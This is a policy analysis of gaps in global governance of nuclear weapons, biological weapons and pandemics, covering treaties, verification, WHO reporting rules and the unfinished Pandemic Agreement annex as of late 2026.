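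The treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, warheads in storage and the other seven nuclear-armed states. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never restarted them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty ended in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

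Rahman told the Prohibition Treaty's conference that there were now no binding limits on strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972. However, the 1972 agreement on offensive missiles expired in 1977, and its successor never came into force. Both sides still said for some years that they would respect the successor, so restraint can outlast a treaty for a while. But without inspections, each side has to rely on satellites and spies. These can count missile silos fairly well but can't easily show how many warheads each missile carries, so planners will tend to assume the worst.

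A new agreement would also be harder to reach than the last one, because China's arsenal is growing quickly. American officials want future limits to include China. China replies that its arsenal is still far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

### Inspectors for everyone else

As a result, inspectors mainly check countries that have no nuclear weapons. The IAEA can count the fuel in a Japanese reactor's storage pond, but it has never had the right to count American, Russian or Chinese warheads. The states whose arsenals could cause a global catastrophe accept few outside checks, and five of them can veto any UN Security Council penalty for refusing more.

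Inspecting warheads is technically difficult because a detailed measurement could reveal how to build one, and the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others do that. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002. They developed instruments that would measure material from a weapon behind a barrier and display only whether it passed the test. Their work suggested that international inspection of some weapons material was possible, but the American and Russian governments never put it into practice.

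In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp saw no sign that the nuclear powers would move significantly towards disarmament in the coming decades. Seven years later, there is little reason to revise that judgement.

### Have treaties prevented nuclear war?

Many strategists would say that nuclear states have avoided war with each other because each could destroy the other in return, not because of global institutions. Rivals negotiated rules directly when they needed them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and later agreed to notify each other of missile tests. World stockpiles have fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986, mostly through agreements between the two countries or unilateral decisions by each. In 1991 their presidents announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or inspectors.

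This is a good argument about the size of the arsenals, but a weaker one about the number of countries that have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American and Soviet pressure on allies explains part of that, and so does the cost of a bomb. Still, a government finds it easier to give up nuclear weapons if inspectors can reassure it that its neighbours have done so too, and no pair of rivals could carry out those inspections for the whole world. Deterrence probably also works better when few states have nuclear weapons, so a treaty that limits their number supports it.

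Deterrence offers less protection against mistakes, because the threat of retaliation can't stop a war that begins when one side wrongly believes it is already under attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, used his own judgement and treated it as a false alarm. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in November 2026 that the risk of miscalculation, escalation and nuclear use was reaching "historic levels", according to Africanews. Her job is to promote disarmament, and nobody can measure the risk precisely, but the loss of inspections and limits makes her concern reasonable.

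### Warning of accidents, but not of war

In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Within months, governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Under the convention, if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border, a member must tell the IAEA and the countries that might be affected without delay. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident and give information that helps predict where the radiation will go. A companion convention deals with requests for help.

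The duty to notify covers civilian and military reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and the transport of nuclear material. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. Members "may" report those, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would. The convention also does not require members to report a missile launch, a weapons test or a false alarm, and its wording is poorly suited to a deliberate attack on a power plant.

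The only early warning of a nuclear attack comes from the satellites and radars of a few military powers, which have no duty to share it with the countries the fallout would reach. The IAEA has emergency networks for accidents, but Rhodes and Kemp found it unclear whether anyone could adapt them to a war or expand them far enough. The war might also damage the networks.

### A new UN panel

Governments also lack an agreed account of what a nuclear war would do. The UN's last major study of the climatic and other global effects dates from the 1980s. Researchers still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and therefore about how badly harvests would fail. In December 2024 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to study these effects again. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it.

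The Secretary-General appointed the panel's 21 members in 2025. The Assembly asked them to examine the physical and social consequences of a nuclear war, from local to planetary scale and from the first days to decades afterwards, including its effects on climate, public health, farming, ecosystems and the world economy. They are due to report in 2027. They can't tell a government to change its war plans, and they have no role in relief. But a credible estimate would give countries far from any target a reason to prepare, because they might suffer badly even if nobody attacked them.

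### Coverage by function

States have covered the spread of nuclear weapons much better than the use of existing ones. The table shows how each function is covered as of December 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | The UN panel; independent researchers | Partial. The panel has yet to report, and warhead totals are estimates |
| Make rules | The NPT; the Prohibition Treaty; the test ban, once in force | Good against new nuclear states. No treaty in force caps any existing arsenal (rule and membership gaps) |
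| Verify | The IAEA; the test-ban network | Good for declared civilian material and large explosions. Nobody inspects warheads (verification gap) |
| Enforce | The Security Council | Weak, and close to absent against a permanent member or its friends (enforcement gap) |
| Warn | The IAEA for accidents; national militaries for attacks | Fair for civilian accidents. No international warning of an attack (mandate gap) |
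| Respond | IAEA emergency networks; general disaster agencies | Very weak for anything larger than an accident (capacity gap) |
| Recover | No specific body | Absent (mandate gap) |

More money would help with response and recovery, but it would do little for rules, verification or enforcement. The IAEA already has trained inspectors. Murphy reports that the four Western powers told its board in November 2026 that the inspectors had long been ready to return to Iran's bombed sites. The test-ban organisation already has most of its monitoring stations. The obstacles are governments that won't let inspectors in or won't ratify the test-ban treaty.

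## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

Inspectors have much less to count with biological weapons than with nuclear weapons. Bacteria and viruses multiply, so a laboratory can grow a stockpile from a single vial, and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines. Most agents that armies developed in the twentieth century, such as anthrax, don't pass from person to person, so an attack would mainly kill people near the site. A contagious pathogen, especially an engineered one, could spread to every country, including the attacker's own.

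The Biological Weapons Convention has banned both kinds of weapon since 1975, but it has no inspectors.

### What the convention bans

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons made by living things) in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They may not own weapons or equipment for spreading such agents in war, or help anyone else get them. The main article doesn't mention using the weapons, but Rhodes and Kemp explain that the convention covers use by referring to the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

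Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events (2022), a reporting service run by the analyst Richard Guthrie, counted 184 members in 2022, up from 165 in 2011, and a few more have joined since. Israel is the only nuclear-armed state that has not joined.

The convention defines what it bans by purpose, with no list of forbidden germs. Under this "general purpose criterion", as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, a biological agent is prohibited unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne of it. The criterion also covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered or built, so the 1972 treaty doesn't need amending to keep up with advances such as genetic engineering.

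But the convention's ban depends on purpose, so it doesn't cover dangerous work with a peaceful aim. A virologist who makes a virus more contagious to study it does not break the convention, however bad an accident might be. No other treaty forbids such experiments either, so this is a rule gap.

The Soviet Union showed how easily a state could ignore the ban. It helped draft the convention, joined it, and then expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No international body discovered the programme. Western governments learned its scale from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

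### How chemical weapons differ

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also uses a general purpose criterion to define what is illegal, but it adds lists of chemicals to guide inspections. Members must declare the plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. Inspectors also watched the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes, which finished in 2023.

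Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on another member's territory, although none has ever done so. Inspection doesn't stop all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force went on to use sarin and chlorine.

The organisation still employs around 500 people. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit has grown from three staff to four since the 2019 comparison by Rhodes and Kemp, and the fourth post runs only until 2027, according to the convention's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Instead of inspections, the convention has "confidence-building measures", yearly forms on which governments describe their high-security laboratories, biodefence research and unusual outbreaks. Only about half of the members submit them, and nobody has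 the power to check them.

### The collapse of 2001

Governments did try to add inspections. In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. A draft in the papers of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to declare its relevant activities to a new organisation within 60 days. The organisation, the number 60 and even the word "verification" were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they haven't agreed.

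By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text. Under it, states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would visit some of these at random, and could investigate a site if one member accused another of cheating there.

The United States rejected the text that July and said redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, that visits would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, and that other states would use the agreement to attack export controls. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the members had to suspend their review conference for a year.

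The United States deserves most of the blame for when the talks failed, but other governments might have prevented agreement anyway. Russia wanted agreed lists and thresholds, which some Western states feared would narrow the ban. Iran and several other developing countries wanted fewer restrictions on exports of biological equipment, and the exporters refused. The members have never formally cancelled the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but they have not reconvened the group.

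### Can anyone verify a ban on biological weapons?

The American objection of 2001 belongs to a more general argument that biology can't be verified. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A dangerous programme can fit into a small, ordinary laboratory.
2. Almost everything in that laboratory also has peaceful uses.
3. Companies and biodefence laboratories have legitimate secrets, so they can't let inspectors see everything.
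4. Inspectors would therefore miss real programmes, and their clean reports would make other states less careful.

The point about size applies more to laboratories than to armies. A military that wants a usable weapon has to test it, build delivery systems, and train and protect its troops. The Soviet programme, for example, was enormous. But a group that wanted to start a pandemic would need very little of this, because infected people would spread the pathogen, so inspection is least likely to work in the case that matters most for existential risk.

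Dual use makes inspection harder but not useless. Inspectors can't tell what a fermenter is for by looking at it, but they can check whether the quantities, staff and records match the owner's explanation. UN inspectors did this in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and found that the country had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium (nutrients for culturing bacteria), far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors needed four years even with the backing of a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country. Inspectors under an ordinary treaty would have weaker powers.

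Chemical companies also worried about their secrets, and negotiators found a workable answer in "managed access", which lets a plant's owners cover equipment or restrict sampling if they satisfy the inspectors' concern in some other way. Biotechnology companies have somewhat more reason to worry, because one stolen cell could contain a firm's whole product. Inspectors could reduce that risk by testing samples on site and leaving them there.

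Verification can be useful without catching nearly everyone, because a government that expects visits must hide more, pay more and trust more people to keep quiet. The claim about false reassurance depends on assuming otherwise. In 1993 government experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but some combinations could help. The same view appears in the Working Group's draft, along with a proposal that volunteers run practice inspections with industry, which would at least produce some evidence.

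On balance, the sceptics are right that nobody could rule out a small secret project. But they haven't shown that inspectors would fail against a large state programme, and the worst known violation was a programme of that kind.

### Four years of drafting

In 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification again. They created a Working Group to propose ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures", and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Like the NPT's review conferences, the group decides by consensus.

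The group hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but didn't, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). The annual meeting of members that followed closed on its first day because Russia objected to the procedures, as it had in the previous two years, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

The talks made more progress in 2026. Delegates mark agreed passages in green, or in yellow if they have agreed them only informally. The coloured share of the draft rose from about 60% to 75% during the February session, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) puts it at 93.5% after the August session. That figure overstates the progress, because all the agreement is provisional, any state may withdraw its agreement if the whole document fails, and the remaining passages contain the hardest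 disputes.

The draft would create two new bodies. A scientific mechanism, including a committee of up to 25 experts, would review new technology for the members, who have no scientific panel of their own. A second mechanism would help poorer countries obtain biological knowledge and equipment for peaceful uses. The 2025 version also raised the support unit's staff to seven, but delegates have since left the number open.

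The draft proposes another working group on verification, which would consider declarations, site visits, investigations of suspected breaches and perhaps a permanent organisation. A United Nations transcript of the last day in August records a compromise on the group's agenda, which now follows the convention's own prohibitions on activities, agents and equipment. Under the 2025 draft, the group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. Routine inspections are therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, even if everything goes well.

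Governments still disagree about whether every verification measure must be legally binding, and whether members can make decisions at their annual meetings or only at the reviews held every five years. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the American security charity NTI, lists export controls among the most contested issues. Some states want easier access to biological materials, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help someone build a weapon. States also disagreed about this in the 1990s.

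Guthrie writes that Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations support the draft's direction. The United States has also resisted some passages, including one on accepting money from non-members such as the European Union.

The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The review conference follows in 2027. If the working group adopts its report, the conference could set up both mechanisms and the verification group. The working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, wants the conference to put some decisions into effect immediately. If the working group fails, Guthrie finds it hard to see what the conference could achieve, because few states would pay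 for four more years of talks. Some delegates are already wondering whether a different forum would work better, and Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol.

### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised specialists after two decades of American reluctance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged governments to use the opening instead of analysing the details.

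Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and his government published no plan, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a veteran of the convention's meetings. American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva that December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of what AI is and how it could help counter biological weapons. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to help governments fill in their yearly forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and trace attacks. He mentioned verification in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI.

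Some of these uses are sensible. Software could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, patents and purchases far faster than four officials could. But many countries declare nothing, and if the software found a discrepancy, nobody would have the right to visit the laboratory. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI could improve how members collect and interpret information but can't create a verification regime they haven't agreed to. In February 2026 American negotiators proposed limiting verification to the articles on possessing and destroying weapons, and many delegations objected.

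### What a state can do about a suspected attack

A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, and the other members must cooperate with any investigation the Council begins. The only such complaint so far was in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories and asked the Council to create a commission of inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Most governments found the evidence unconvincing, so the result was probably right, but an honest complaint against a permanent member would face a veto too.

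The Secretary-General's Mechanism avoids the Security Council veto. Since 1987, any UN member has been able to report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, who can send investigators without the Council's approval. He has no permanent team and draws on a list of experts and laboratories that governments nominate. Investigators have used the mechanism for chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and in Syria in 2013, but never for a biological attack. They can investigate only alleged use, so they can't look into a secret programme whose weapons haven't been used, and they need a country's permission to enter.

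The procedure is also poorly suited to cases where nobody knows whether there has been an attack. The World Health Organization deals with natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General needs an allegation that someone used a weapon before investigating. A laboratory leak might look like a natural outbreak, an attack, or neither. A WHO advisory group reported in 2025 that it still couldn't settle the origin of Covid-19, partly because China had not provided data the group had requested.

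NTI, the charity that reported on the August talks, has proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism under the Secretary-General to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin. Like the WHO, a permanent team couldn't enter a country without its consent. But it could arrive sooner, when samples are often most useful, and follow procedures that governments had accepted before anyone was under suspicion.

Members have promised to help the victim of an attack once the Security Council decides that a breach has put the victim in danger. No state has ever invoked this promise. The Working Group's draft would add a standard request form and a database of the medical teams, mobile laboratories and equipment that governments volunteer to lend.

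### Terrorists and mail-order DNA

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers non-state groups, which the convention leaves to national governments. Every state must make it a crime for such groups to acquire biological weapons, and must control related materials at home and at its borders. A committee collects reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it can't inspect laboratories or punish governments that do nothing. The quality of the controls therefore depends on each country's laws and police.

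The resolution doesn't mention synthetic DNA, which customers can order by email. Companies that make it can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. If one matches, staff check who the customer is and what the order is for. Since 2009, members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have promised to screen their orders this way. They account for most of the market, but competitors who skip the checks save money and may attract impatient customers.

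Even careful DNA suppliers see only their own orders, and no international body compares orders across firms. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that print short pieces of DNA without going through a supplier, so those sequences may not be checked unless the manufacturer builds checks into the machine.

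National rules on screening DNA orders vary widely. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The same year, the United States told scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the policy didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025. A buyer stopped by one country's rules may still find a supplier in another. Screening can't catch a state that makes its own DNA, but it is one of the few checks that could stop a small group before it had a pathogen.

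### Coverage by function

The rules against biological weapons are better than the nuclear ones because they apply equally to all members and also cover weapons that don't exist yet. But almost everything meant to put the rules into practice is weak, as the table shows for December 2026.

| Function | Who performs it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | National academies, charities and governments | Partial. The convention's own scientific mechanism is still a draft (mandate gap) |
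| Make rules | The convention, the Geneva Protocol and Resolution 1540 | Strong against hostile purposes. No binding global rule on risky peaceful research or DNA sales (rule gap) |
| Verify | Nobody; about half of members send in yearly forms | Absent (verification gap) |
| Enforce | The Security Council against states; national police against individuals | Weak against states, uneven against individuals (enforcement gap) |
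| Warn | Health agencies for outbreaks; intelligence services for secret programmes | Partial. No body has the job of establishing an unexplained outbreak's origin (mandate gap) |
| Respond | Health agencies, and members' untested promise of help | Weak. The convention has no teams or supplies of its own (capacity gap) |
| Recover | No specific body | Absent (mandate gap) |

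## Pandemics: duties to report, and the unfinished agreement on sharing

At the start of an outbreak, nobody may know whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. Whatever the cause, governments' duties come from the International Health Regulations. The WHO's members adopted the 1969 version to stop the spread of six diseases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments*. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, they rewrote the regulations to cover any event that could spread disease across borders.

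The regulations had 197 parties at the end of 2025, slightly more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026) describes an unusual rule that partly explains why they reach so many countries. The regulations bind every WHO member that doesn't opt out, so a government can take on new duties without taking any action.

The WHO links COVID-19 to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023, according to Gulf News' *Global progress on WHO Pandemic Agreement as nations bolster health defenses*. That is about one person in 400, so a catastrophe that killed 10% of the world's population would kill roughly forty times as many people.

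### What a government must report

Local health workers who see more illness or death than usual must tell their superiors. Once an urgent report reaches the capital, national officials have 48 hours to assess it. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox and new types of human influenza.

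The government then has to keep sending details, including case numbers and laboratory results. But the duty does not expressly cover pathogen samples or genetic sequences, which laboratories need to make tests and vaccines.

The WHO can also act on news reports, social media or tips from doctors. It must then ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. The regulations call this "verification", but it is much weaker than verification in arms control because the government supplies information about itself, and WHO staff can't enter the country to check without permission.

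In December 2019 the WHO learned of a pneumonia cluster in Wuhan partly by accident, when its staff in China saw a notice on the city health authority's website. The WHO asked the Chinese government about it on 1 January 2020 and received details on 3 January, missing the 24-hour deadline in the rules. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published a sequence until 11 January, and officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. Even a reply within 24 hours is of little use if it omits the most important facts.

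### Declaring an emergency

The WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected government and a committee of outside experts, then decides alone. The government can argue its case before the committee, but can't postpone the meeting or veto the declaration. In this respect the Director-General has more freedom than the head of the IAEA, who can only report a suspected breach to a board of governments.

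The committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided, so Tedros waited. He declared an emergency on 30 January, when the WHO knew of 98 cases outside China. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so a week earlier. The delay probably mattered less than how little many governments did in February, after the declaration. They reacted more strongly on 11 March, when Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal meaning in the regulations at the time.

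### Advice that governments can ignore

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations on matters such as screening, travel and trade. These are only advice, and they lapse after three months unless he renews them. Governments may adopt stricter measures on scientific grounds, but must explain any that seriously disrupt travel or trade.

In January 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions, but dozens of governments imposed them. The regulations' article on extra measures is so unclear that Habibi and colleagues (2020) took 68 pages to explain what it allows. The WHO's advice was also open to doubt. New Zealand closed its borders and had very few deaths in the first two years, although being a remote island country helped.

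The more serious problem is that travel bans penalize countries for reporting outbreaks. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted flights from southern Africa, even though the variant was already in Europe. This gives health ministers a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting the next variant.

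Very little happens to a government that breaks the rules. A country harmed by another's travel restrictions can ask for consultations. For other disputes, WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005) provides for negotiation, referral to the Director-General, or arbitration if both sides agree. WHO can't fine or suspend a government for concealing an outbreak. It can share what it knows with other countries, which may embarrass the government, but by then the disease may have spread.

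### What the 2024 amendments changed

After COVID-19, governments submitted more than 300 proposals to amend the International Health Regulations. In June 2024 they adopted a much smaller set, which took effect for most countries in September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) contains the text.

The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert, for a disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. If a government refuses the WHO's help and the danger is great enough, the WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows, a change from "may" in the old text.

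Governments did not add penalties. The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger body to monitor compliance, but the negotiators settled on a committee that is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". Developing countries asked for a new fund but got a mechanism to coordinate existing funding and seek more. The amendments also require the WHO to help countries get fair access to vaccines and medicines. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), a paper from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, welcomes this but notes that the WHO has limited authority to do it.

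Eleven governments initially rejected the amendments. Seven mainly needed parliamentary approval, and one of these, Canada, has since accepted. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected for political reasons. Because the amendments do not bind every country, the same outbreak could now trigger different duties in different countries.

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo has been the first hard test of the amended rules. The WHO declared an emergency in May 2026, when Congolese authorities had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). In 2014 it had waited until West Africa had about 1,700 cases. The early warning did not contain the disease, and by 17 November the WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The epidemic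 is in a region with armed conflict, and when it began, no vaccine was approved for this type of Ebola.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The regulations mostly concern information. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which also covers prevention, research, manufacturing and the supply of medical products. They postponed its hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect.

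Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences with laboratories elsewhere. In return, participating manufacturers would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, they would aim to supply it with 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article by a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, confirms these terms and acknowledges that nothing in the agreement lets the WHO impose lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

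Governments have made a smaller bargain of this kind before. In 2006 and 2007 the system for sharing influenza samples broke down after Indonesia objected that foreign companies would use its samples to make vaccines it couldn't afford. Rhodes and Kemp describe the resulting framework, under which the WHO tracks influenza samples and arranges vaccines and treatments for developing countries. There is no equivalent framework for other pathogens.

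The members missed their original deadline of May 2026 for finishing the annex and extended it to the World Health Assembly of May 2027, or an earlier special session. Their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members recommitted to the 2027 date. Three more rounds follow between January and March. Even if the Assembly adopts the annex on time, the agreement is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

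### What poorer and richer countries want

Governments of poorer countries remember waiting for COVID-19 vaccines. Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing doses, aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021 but reached its first billion only in January 2022. Once a country publishes a pathogen's genetic sequence, it can't take it back, so it has little left to bargain with. Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries that want stronger commitments on equity, said they did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

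Richer countries, where most of the large vaccine companies are based, worry about delay. Scientists may need a sequence within hours, and requiring every user to sign a contract could slow them down. Joining is also voluntary for companies, and if the terms are too costly they may stay out, in which case the WHO's 20% share would amount to very little.

The two sides also disagree about when the duties begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, writes for the Third World Network, a campaign group that sides with developing countries. He reports that many governments, especially in developed countries, want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union fears that a government might otherwise not report a pathogen because nobody was yet in danger. Other governments reply that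 their scientists may find such a pathogen in remote wildlife, and they want to assess the risk before notifying the WHO.

Some developed countries also want access to pathogens that could cause a lesser emergency, but would commit to supplying vaccines or treatments only once there is a pandemic. One delegate from a developing country told the Third World Network that his side would accept no duty to share on those terms. This objection is the strongest part of the poorer countries' case. Early supplies could help stop an outbreak where it starts, which would protect everyone, and they would give governments a reason to report it.

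The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of their own samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional centre for access and another with the WHO for sharing the benefits. That would protect the countries' bargaining power, but a company facing several outbreaks might have to negotiate several times when it had the least time to spare.

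Tedros has cited this year's outbreaks as a reason to finish the treaty quickly, according to Euronews' *WHO chief* (2026). The Congolese Ebola epidemic supports that argument less than it might seem to. The 20% target applies only in a pandemic emergency, which the WHO had not declared when it raised the alarm in May, and manufacturers have no vaccine for this epidemic to share. The epidemic is a better argument for early benefits and for research before an outbreak.

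Ramesh Thakur, the co-author of the typology of gaps, opposes the agreement for other reasons. *Pandemic Preparedness* (A Sense of Place Magazine, 2026) reports his argument that poorer countries would accept firm duties in return for vague promises, as they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also thinks that planning for frequent severe pandemics takes money from malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which kill more people in poor countries. The magazine supports this with the low death toll from outbreaks between 2000 and 2019, a period that ends just before COVID-19. The comparison with malaria is a serious point about ordinary health spending, but it is less convincing for existential risk, since nobody can estimate the danger of engineered pathogens from past natural outbreaks.

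World leaders discussed pandemics at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026. The Assembly then adopted a political declaration in which it welcomed the agreement and urged negotiators to finish the annex. The declaration isn't binding, and the negotiators already work for the governments that approved it.

### Money, and the American withdrawal

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. It had been the largest donor, giving about $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023, roughly 15% of the organisation's income. Before it left, the other members approved a core budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed, and raised their fees by 20%. In late 2025 the WHO expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026.

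The withdrawal also affects how freely the WHO can spend its remaining money. A Sense of Place Magazine notes that the WHO now depends more on a few large contributors such as the Gates Foundation. Donors earmark most of the budget, so officials can't easily move money given for one disease to an unexpected outbreak of another. American companies could still sign contracts under the annex, but their government would have no duty under the agreement to let the doses leave the country.

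A separate Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries pay for laboratories, surveillance and trained staff. By late 2024 governments and charities had pledged about $3 billion, including up to $667 million from the Biden administration. The fund awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants. A Sense of Place Magazine puts proposed spending on preparedness at about $31 billion a year. Critics dispute that figure, but even a third of it would be far more than the $3 billion pledged to the fund.

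The Pandemic Fund finances preparation, and money for the response can be slow to arrive. The World Bank's earlier Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility released about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in spring 2020, after the death toll and other measures had passed fixed thresholds.

### Animals and plants

Many human epidemics start in animals, and a disease of crops or livestock could cause a famine without infecting people. The World Organisation for Animal Health sets standards for controlling animal diseases and collects reports of outbreaks. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also works on animal disease and hosts the International Plant Protection Convention, which covers plant pests and diseases.

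Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that the agencies for animal health and food ran a joint early warning system with the WHO for threats that pass between animals and people. The two agencies also shared a network of influenza experts. The UN Environment Programme formally joined the partnership in 2022. These links are useful, but the agencies still depend on what farmers and governments report. When American officials confirmed bird flu in dairy cattle in March 2024, the virus had probably been spreading in herds for months. Farmers had little reason to test their animals because a positive result could cost them money.

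### A much worse pathogen

The legal duty to report also covers engineered pathogens and deliberate attacks, because the regulations define disease regardless of its origin. But the practical difficulties would be greater than in a natural outbreak. A government that had released the pathogen, or let it escape, would have a strong motive to lie. Terrorists might infect people in several cities at once, while the procedures work best for an outbreak that starts in one place. The WHO also has no police powers, and the UN Secretary-General's team is responsible for investigating alleged attacks.

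The warning system could also fail against an unusually dangerous pathogen. Doctors notice outbreaks when more people than usual fall ill. If infected people felt well for weeks while spreading the disease, it could reach most countries before anyone had something to report, and meeting every reporting deadline would then do little to help.

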